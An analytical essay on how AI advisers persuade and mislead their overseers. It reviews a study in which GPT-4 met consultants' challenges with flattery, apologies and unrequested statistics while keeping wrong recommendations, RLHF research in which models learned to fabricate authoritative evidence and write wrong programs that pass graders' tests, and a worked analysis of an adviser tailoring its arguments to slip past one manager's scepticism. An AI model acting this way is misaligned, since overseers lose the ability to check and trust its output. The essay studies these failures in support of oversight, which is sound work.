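The consultants had up to an hour to write a note to the chief executive of Kleding, a fictitious clothing company, recommending which of its men's, women's or children's brands to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

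Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues analysed the conversations in a working paper called *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that they logged every exchange, a total of 4,339 prompts, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. According to State of AI, a consultant's website, people challenged the model by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies or arguing for an alternative, and the model used 14 tactics. The researchers grouped these under Aristotle's headings of ethos (credibility), logos (logic) and pathos (emotion). They classed an apology that made an error sound minor as ethos, a comparison full of precise figures as logos, and agreement with the user as pathos.

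Accounts of the study disagree about how many consultants took part. Walsh gives 72, but Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244. Probably 244 people used GPT-4 for the task and 72 of them challenged its answers. The task came from a larger trial that gave it to 373 consultants in three groups, two of which had GPT-4. If the groups were equal in size, about 249 people would have used it. The total of 4,339 prompts also fits 244 users, who would have sent about 18 each, a plausible number for an hour's work. If only 72 people had sent them, each would have sent 60, or one a minute, while also reading the interviews and writing the note.

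On this reading, about 30% of the consultants challenged the model in the chat. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, counts 132 attempts, fewer than two per person. The other 70% did not necessarily accept GPT-4's answer unchecked, since they may have compared it with the spreadsheet without mentioning it in the chat.

Walsh describes how the replies escalated. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and information in its favour, much of it data and analysis that nobody had requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 also apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and transparency, but it did not change the recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals, with claims about its credibility,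 more logical argument and more attempts at rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and added that the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data.

A consultant could easily mistake some of these replies for a reassessment of the recommendation. If someone points out that GPT-4 has miscalculated a brand's growth, the model might apologise, correct the figure and recommend the same brand. The recommendation now looks better tested, although nobody has tested it against the clue in the interviews.

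### Whether the consultants gave in

Randazzo told Walsh that the person checking is either persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. But Walsh does not say how many of the 72 consultants gave in, and a classification of GPT-4's replies cannot show this because it does not measure what the consultants decided.

The larger trial comes closest to an answer. Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6%, and those with GPT-4 and a brief overview of prompt writing 60%. Access to GPT-4 led to about 14 more wrong recommendations per 100 consultants without the overview and about 25 more with it, though most consultants in both groups still chose correctly. The task was close to their normal work and their employer rewarded good performance, so lack of motivation is a poor explanation for the errors. However, the averages combine consultants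 who challenged GPT-4 with those who did not, so the challengers may have done better or worse than the rest.

The overview of prompt writing does not seem to have helped. With about 125 people in each group, chance could just about explain the 10-point gap between those who received it and those who had only GPT-4. But the result does not support the idea that general training in using a model makes people better at catching its mistakes.

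The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) doubts that the Kleding case has a correct answer. He suggests that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's expert judgement. But without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the same brand out of three, which would be surprising if the evidence favoured none of them. Their similar training could have led them to the same mistake. Even so, GPT-4 moved professionals away from the conclusion most of them would have reached by themselves.

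Downes has a better point when he says that GPT-4 was imitating how people respond when asked to validate an answer. A junior analyst whose manager questions a recommendation will also produce more figures and apologise for any slips. The study had no human advisers for comparison. The researchers also did not assign anyone at random to challenge the model, so the escalation might partly reflect how replies change over any long conversation. They used a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, but an adviser ought to defend a correct answer. An overseer therefore can't learn anything from a model's persistence without knowing whether it persists less when it is wrong.

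GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and other models have the opposite fault. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) reports on research in which seven models gave way to misinformed users. If an overseer challenges such a model and it retracts its answer, the overseer has not learned much either, because the model might have retracted a correct answer just as readily.

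### Training a model on approval

GPT-4 could adapt its replies to each consultant's objections. Training can also make a model harder to check before the overseer sees it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a very common method of training language models.

In RLHF, people rate a sample of a language model's answers. Paying them to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

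Developers want correct answers, but training on human ratings rewards answers that people would probably approve. Suppose a model cannot answer a question and writes two arguments for the same wrong choice. One contradicts itself, while the other is consistent and cites an invented statistic. Raters in a hurry reject the first and approve the second. The reward model learns to score consistent arguments with statistics highly, and the language model learns to write more of them. After thousands of rounds, the language model still makes mistakes, but fewer of the kind that raters notice. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a goal of deceiving anyone.

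Wen and colleagues tested two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. People judged the models' output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

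The 35 people who judged the reading answers included teachers, writers and editors. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes, and reading it in full would have taken 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 10 people who judged programs were engineering and computer science students. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had already dismissed candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

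The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from earlier human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the graders' judgements, almost as high as the correlation between graders (0.63).

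The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of similar answers | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
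| Judgements that were wrong before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judgements that were wrong after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely increased the share of correct answers, but graders approved more answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading (with the first reward) and by 18.3 on programming, a relative increase of about 60%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

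A higher false positive rate makes a grader's approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and a grader approves 80% of those. If the grader also approves 41.0% of the wrong answers, about 34% of the approved answers are wrong. If the grader approves 65.1% of the wrong answers, that share rises to about 45%. The grader might well think the model had improved, since approvals would rise from about 60 answers in 100 to 73.

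### How the graders missed the mistakes

The graders put no less effort into checking the model's work after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of graders made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people do not account for the average increase.

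On reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before and looked authoritative afterwards. The model also stopped arguing for one answer and then the other in the same reply, which had been an easy mistake to spot. Sometimes it quoted real but unrepresentative fragments of the passage, so a grader who looked up a quotation would find it.

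After RLHF, the programming model's wrong programs could get past the graders' checks. Graders wrote only a few simple tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one, but later ones could pass them all. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so graders relied even more on running tests. Graders habitually scanned for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the model now wrote less of it. These changes came from a reward for passing two easy tests, though a programmer who made them deliberately would be sabotaging the review.

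The results may exaggerate how much RLHF misleads people in general. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as the reading model's input, but not the passage. If the model did not see the passage, it had little chance to become more accurate and could earn more reward mainly by arguing better. However, the model could quote from passages, and its accuracy rose when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Still, the experiment is probably most informative about questions that a model cannot answer well. The programming result is also less direct evidence about human approval, because the reward came from tests rather than people. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but graders then give them harder work, where mistakes take longer to find.

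Rewarding correctness instead of approval reduced the problem. Wen and colleagues trained versions of both models this way and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. More of the answers were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less. But the reading model's explanations became unconvincing, since the training didn't reward good ones, and graders often chose "unsure". An overseer would get better answers from this model but less help in deciding which to accept.

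This remedy also needs an answer key, which the researchers had because untimed readers had already settled the right answers to the reading questions and each programming problem came with about 34 tests. Nobody has an equivalent for a business strategy or a policy recommendation. Developers can reward a model for advice that people like, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings to the training of GPT-4o, but they often find out much later, or never, whether the advice was good.

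Probes, which are small detectors trained on a network's internal activity, did not solve the problem either. Earlier researchers had used one to identify bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. A detector's success at catching planted deception is therefore weak evidence that it will catch mistakes that merely became persuasive during training.

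### Doctors who received wrong advice

Several experiments suggest that a model's explanations do not help professionals much in noticing when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing the clinicians visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained significant errors.

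Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports a similar result from an experiment outside medicine, in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others also saw its reasons. The reasons made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate. A model that explains its own recommendation gives the reader more argument, but it may not give any new evidence.

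Professionals do not always follow wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without help from an image model. The model's on-screen prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of these 120 (10%) the pathologist adopted the error and became less accurate as a result. Some of the other wrong predictions may have caused no measurable harm only because the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

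Two differences between this system and GPT-4 probably helped. The system displayed a prediction but did not argue for it when challenged, and the pathologists could check the prediction against the tissue. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a written case summary has less to check its answer against, unless the doctor can still examine the patient.

Doctors can still benefit from models' advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both benefit and harm. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether they used AI for a first or a second opinion. A hospital that banned the models would lose these gains, so hospitals need a way to check the models' advice that takes less work than doing every diagnosis twice.

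### Checking outside the conversation

According to Walsh's summary, the researchers who studied the BCG consultants recommend that organisations train employees to recognise persuasive tactics, ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident narratives, and check facts outside the chat. They also recommend running "judge agents", separate models that criticise the first model's output. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, quote the working paper's call for "parallel agents or complementary mechanisms of oversight" and suggest watching for warning signs, such as replies that grow longer or more confident under challenge.

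The consultant study did not test these suggestions, and some look weaker than others. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a judge agent may share the first model's. A neutral tone may only make bad advice harder to recognise, since flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues worked just as well in a machine-like style. The warning signs would also flag an honest adviser who answered thoroughly.

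The case for checking outside the chat is stronger. Skills4Good AI illustrates it with an imagined lawyer, Sofia, who doubts that a court decision supports her argument about a commercial contract. When she asks the AI tool to look again, it thanks her, calls the problem a nuance and cites three more authorities. She then reads the decision, which does not depend on the system that produced both answers, and finds that the court had limited its ruling to consumer contracts.

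A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a manager thinks a model's recommendation is 70% likely to be right. When the manager objects, a stubborn model defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, while a pliable model defends 20% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. An independent record, such as a court decision or a set of accounts, confirms 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

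| How the manager checks | Correct belief if the answer survives | Correct belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to a stubborn model | 71% | 54% |
| Objects to a pliable model | 82% | 67% |
| Consults an independent record | 96% | 11% |

The stubborn model's defence should move the manager's belief by one point, however many tables it includes. The pliable model's retraction should lower belief by only three points, although the manager will feel they have won the argument. The manager learns more when the pliable model does not retract, but that seldom happens. Consulting the record is much more informative because its contents do not depend on the manager's objection or on the model's skill in answering it.

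Questions are still useful when they lead to something the overseer can check. A consultant who asks "Which interview supports this?" can open the interview the model cites, whereas asking "Are you sure?" invites another argument. The consultant does have to open it, because a model can invent a reference or quote one selectively.

Checking outside the conversation can also fail if the check is predictable. The students who graded programs ran the code on tests they had written themselves but still accepted wrong programs, because training had rewarded programs for passing the kind of simple tests they tended to write. In one example, a wrong program passed all four of a grader's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. If the grader had drawn four tests at random from the full set, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268⁴) of passing them all. A manager who only ever checks the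 totals in reports may likewise receive reports with correct totals and errors elsewhere.

Even by checking claims at random, an overseer cannot find what an adviser has left out, as with the furnace salesman's chart. GPT-4 had processed the financial data correctly, so a consultant could have checked ten of its figures against the spreadsheet and found them all accurate. The consultant had to read the interviews to find the missing clue.

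## Advisers that model the listener's psychology

The model whose wrong programs the student graders accepted had no information about any particular grader. An adviser that worked for one manager for a year could learn which figures she checks, which colleagues she trusts and what kind of argument she finds hard to reject.

Such an adviser might predict what would change the manager's mind better than she could herself. For example, it might detect that she approves nearly every proposal that mentions a competitor, even though she thinks she decides based on the numbers. Predicting what would change her mind is easy to confuse with inferring her traits, such as how anxious or agreeable she is, or with predicting her answers to questions about her opinions. A model could do both of those well and still fail to predict which argument would persuade her.

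### Traits and answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played games for real money, then repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about each person and predicted survey answers that the researchers had withheld.

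| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites the best-known result from this line of work, that simulations based on interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again. Always guessing the most common answer would reach 75% on the same measure (59.3 / 79.5), so a more informative result is that the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency.

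None of the simulations predicted people's answers better than their own answers two weeks later did, though in principle a simulation could do so without deep insight. For example, if someone would say yes to a question 80% of the time, their answers on two occasions would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an observer who always predicts yes would be right 80% of the time.

The model was moderately good at inferring personality. When it had both the interview and the survey, its estimates of people's traits were off by an average of 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Assuming that everyone was average gave an error of 0.65 points, and people's own scores differed by an average of 0.30 points when they retook the test.

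When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 words, the model's accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A manager who uses a chatbot every day will soon have written that much to it, though seldom about personal subjects the interviews covered, such as childhood and religion.

In the money games, however, knowing more about people did not help the model predict how much they would share or contribute, and its predictions were no more accurate than assuming that everyone behaved like the average participant. Approving a budget has consequences, as the choices in those games did, so an adviser that can predict a manager's opinions may be much worse at predicting her decisions.

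### Which argument will work

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied predictions of persuasion using r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers had secretly posted. Users there mark the replies that change their minds. Chen, Chen and Li collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the part of the poster, read the replies one at a time, and judged whether each would change their view.

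The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models' answers matched one another considerably more than they matched the people's. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. An adviser normally predicts a person's reaction from outside instead of playing that person. When the researchers asked the models to predict reactions this way, all eight underestimated how many people would change their minds.

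The models had no information about the writers beyond their posts, so a profile might have improved the predictions. Some replies that counted as failures may have succeeded later in the discussion. Whether someone changes their mind may also depend on their mood or on what else they read that day, which nobody could tell from the text. The low scores therefore do not show that a person would have predicted any better.

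An adviser could also rehearse its arguments on a simulated listener. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. The real listeners reported their beliefs after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

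Language models that simply played the listener were far too easy to sway. Merely repeating that the claim was true, or false, moved them more on average than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved a simulated listener 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved it less than one point.

Moore and colleagues built a better simulation, which tracks a network of related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. It ranked the crude persuader last of six, whereas the two simpler simulations ranked it first and second. An adviser that practised on one of the simpler simulations could learn to repeat itself. Even the better simulation was not very good at predicting individuals. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the 0.151 from using the results of other people who had started with similar beliefs.

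Simulations may be more useful for learning what works on people in general. Park and colleagues repeated five social science experiments. Their best simulations typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold, but effects that were larger among the human participants were mostly larger in the simulations too. Five experiments is a small sample, though, and the message that works best on average may not work on the manager.

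### Experiments with personal information

A model might use personal information well even if it can't predict what will work. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that gave a persuader information about the listener and measured whether it helped.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received personal information about the participant they were debating. The researchers then measured how far participants agreed with their opponent, compared with those who had debated a human without this information.

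When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of higher agreement with it were 81.7% greater than in debates with a human. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% greater, a difference that could be due to chance. If half of the people who debated a human had reached a given level of agreement, about 65% would have reached it with the informed GPT-4 and 55% with the uninformed one. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the information.

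Both percentages compare GPT-4 with people, so neither measures the effect of the information on its own. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.817 / 1.213) suggests that the information raised the odds by about 50%. This estimate is very uncertain because each condition had only 150 debates. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 117%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a gain of between half a point and 11 points.

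Larger experiments suggest a figure at the bottom of that range. In their 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. The first gave the model the listener's initial rating and reasons. The second trained the model on conversations labelled with such information and nine facts about each person. The third used the same information to train the system that chose between draft replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point.

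Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from adapting the argument to the listener. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a direct argument over six turns, or an interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did about as well as the general one, and the interview was often the weakest. The experiments could have missed a difference of a point or so, but probably not one of two points.

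Argyle and colleagues cite Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who also found little gain from tailoring messages with a language model, and other work that found significant benefits. Small samples and different comparisons explain some of the disagreement. Salvi's team compared GPT-4, given information about the listener, with people who had none, so their main figure includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without that information.

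Another reason may be that the models made little use of the personal data they had. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each message, the tailored and general messages made largely the same arguments. GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the arguments themselves. In the *Science* study, even a model with no personal data could read everything the listener typed, including their objections, so the 0.43 points are the gain from adding personal data to a conversation that was already responsive.

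The Zurich researchers' secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView is harder to interpret. GPT-4o sometimes invented a personal history, so it is unclear how much of its success came from choosing arguments to suit the reader and how much from lying about who was writing. Ordinary users also choose which posts to answer, so the model and the human commenters may not have faced equally persuadable people. Repeating the study in that form to settle these doubts would be unethical, because users did not consent to it and someone in distress could have mistaken a chatbot for a professional.

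The best estimate is therefore a gain of less than a point for the kinds of information that researchers have tried. None of these experiments gave the model a record of which arguments had persuaded the listener before. A manager's regular adviser would have such a record.

### Heart rate and pupil size

In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a chatbot information that people had not chosen to share. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the researchers gave the model the readings and told it to infer the person's state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

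In the first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. The readings were associated with 0.57 points of extra movement on the seven-point scale, or nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

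The readings may not have caused the improvement either. The model was told to infer the person's state only when it had the readings, so simply trying to adapt may have been enough. It also asked fewer questions when it had them (68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them), and plain statements may be more convincing. The researchers could have separated these explanations by sometimes giving the model another person's readings.

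After participants learned about the sensing, its effect on their ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, while its effect on their opinions did not detectably shrink. Similarly, the labels warning of flattery lowered trust in the chatbot more clearly than they lowered its influence. The sensing study had few participants, and the disclosure always came at the halfway point, so its result is only suggestive. One participant who knew about the signals said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". An overseer can take off a headset, but watches and earbuds can also supply heart rate.

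### When the adviser can predict the doubts

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue that people know from everyday experience and stories how other people go wrong, and have had thousands of years to develop laws and customs in response. People have much less experience with AI systems, which may change faster than people can learn about them. Burtell and Woodside also point out that a model can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters.

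An adviser that could also predict what makes a particular overseer suspicious could defeat her scepticism without making her any more trusting. Suppose a manager rejects any recommendation that comes with pressure to decide quickly, and an adviser gives her 500 misleading recommendations and 500 honest ones. If 60% of the misleading ones and 10% of the honest ones come with that pressure, she rejects 300 misleading recommendations and 50 honest ones. An adviser that knows her rule can drop the pressure whenever it misleads her. She then accepts all the misleading recommendations and still rejects the 50 honest ones, where the matter may really have been urgent. She is as vigilant as before, but only honest recommendations now come with the pressure she treats as a warning sign.

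The same thing can happen to her general discount. The share of false claims that an adviser can argue convincingly, *f*, depends on the listener as well as the adviser, so write *f*ᵢ for its value with listener *i*. If half of all claims are true and the adviser argues 90% of the true ones convincingly, her belief after a convincing argument should be

0.9 / (0.9 + *f*ᵢ).

Suppose the adviser has five arguments for each false claim, and each has an independent 30% chance of convincing her. If it picks one at random, *f*ᵢ is 30%. If it could always predict which would work, it would fail only when all five were unconvincing, so *f*ᵢ would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The middle rows of the table assume that the adviser labels each argument as likely to work or not, is equally accurate for arguments that would work and arguments that wouldn't, and picks one labelled likely to work if there is one.

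| How the adviser chooses among five arguments | *f*ᵢ | Correct belief after a convincing argument | Overconfidence if she assumes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 0.75 | None |
| With predictions that are right 59% of the time | 37% | 0.71 | 4 points |
| With predictions that are right 80% of the time | 58% | 0.61 | 14 points |
| With perfect predictions | 83% | 0.52 | 23 points |

The best model in the study of Reddit replies was 59% accurate. A manager whose adviser predicted her reactions that accurately would be only slightly overconfident if she ignored its knowledge of her. If the adviser predicted her reactions perfectly, its convincing arguments would be almost worthless as evidence, even though it had no better arguments than before.

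Testing the adviser on other people would not reveal the problem. A company might measure *f* with a hundred employees and get 30%, which would be correct for them but far too low for a manager whose reactions the adviser had learned.

The calculation probably overstates the danger for an overseer who knows the subject. She may reject all five arguments for the same reason, and then the adviser gains little from choosing among them. Predicting what a listener will do also helps the adviser only with things it controls. An adviser that expects a manager to open the company's accounts can avoid misquoting them, but it cannot change the accounts if it has no access to them.

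### Volume or insight

A good reply to this argument is that models out-persuade people today by supplying more claims, not by understanding their listeners. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models lost their lead over coached debaters. The kind of listener made surprisingly little difference. The models' lead over people was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and of 14 listener characteristics, only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue detectably changed the size of the lead.

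Listeners in the donation experiment rated the model as more empathetic than the canvassers. But they also gave it higher ratings on all 14 statements about its methods of persuasion, so they may just have been describing what it felt like to be convinced.

The five-argument example helps explain why saying more works so well. An adviser that knows nothing about its listener can present all five arguments. If one good argument is enough and the weak ones do no harm, it will succeed 83% of the time, as often as an adviser with perfect insight. Asking for only the best argument would bring its success rate back to 30%, but would not affect the adviser that knows which one to choose. A limit on length is therefore a better defence against today's models than against one that could predict its listener.

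The number of claims does not explain the whole persuasive effect, however. In the *Science* study, the system that chose between draft replies made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the study's average of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. That average came from comparing different instructions and may not apply here, but the system probably learned to select for more than the number of claims. It seems to have learned mostly what works on people in general or at a given point in a conversation, since personal information added so little.

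Models could predict people better if developers trained them on the right records. Park and colleagues found that a smaller, freely available model predicted 69.0% of survey answers from people's interviews and surveys, and 75.2% after training on how other participants had answered the same questions. An assistant that made five recommendations every working day would collect more than 1,000 of its manager's approvals and rejections in a year, along with the argument that preceded each. Developers who used those records to train it to win her approval would also be training it to predict her, even if they didn't think of it that way.

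### An experiment on scepticism itself

None of the studies reviewed here tested whether people's scepticism changes with how well an adviser understands them. The personalisation experiments measured how far opinions moved, which does not show whether people became worse at rejecting false claims. The quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did measure how often people rejected false arguments, but the model had no personal data about them. Wei and colleagues did not measure persuasion knowledge. The small gains from personal data are only indirect evidence that an adviser's understanding of the listener has not weakened scepticism much so far.

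A longer version of the quiz could test it. In the first session, participants would judge several dozen claims after reading different arguments for them, and the researchers would record which arguments worked on whom. In the second, participants would answer new questions for money, with an adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The adviser would have no record of the participant in one group, the participant's own record from the first session in another, and a stranger's record, presented as the participant's own, in a third. Comparing the last two groups would show whether any effect came from accurate knowledge or just from the model's attempt to adapt. Every adviser would be limited to the same number of claims, so that volume could not explain the results.

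The researchers would first need to test how accurately each adviser predicted which arguments would work, using arguments it had not seen. Otherwise, a null result might only mean that the adviser had learned nothing from its file on the listener. The researchers would then compare how often people accepted true and false claims, and how much they trusted the adviser. If accurate files made people accept more false claims but no more true ones, and their trust in the adviser stayed the same, their scepticism would have weakened without their noticing. If people accepted more of both, the adviser would simply have become more persuasive.

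To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted false claims from 45% to 50%, the experiment would need about 1,600 judgements of false claims in each group. If each person judged five such claims, that would require at least 320 people per group, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

Before the second session, participants should also predict which of several arguments they would find most convincing. Comparing their predictions with the adviser's would show whether the adviser predicted their choices more accurately than they did, and whether the people for whom this was true were the easiest to mislead.
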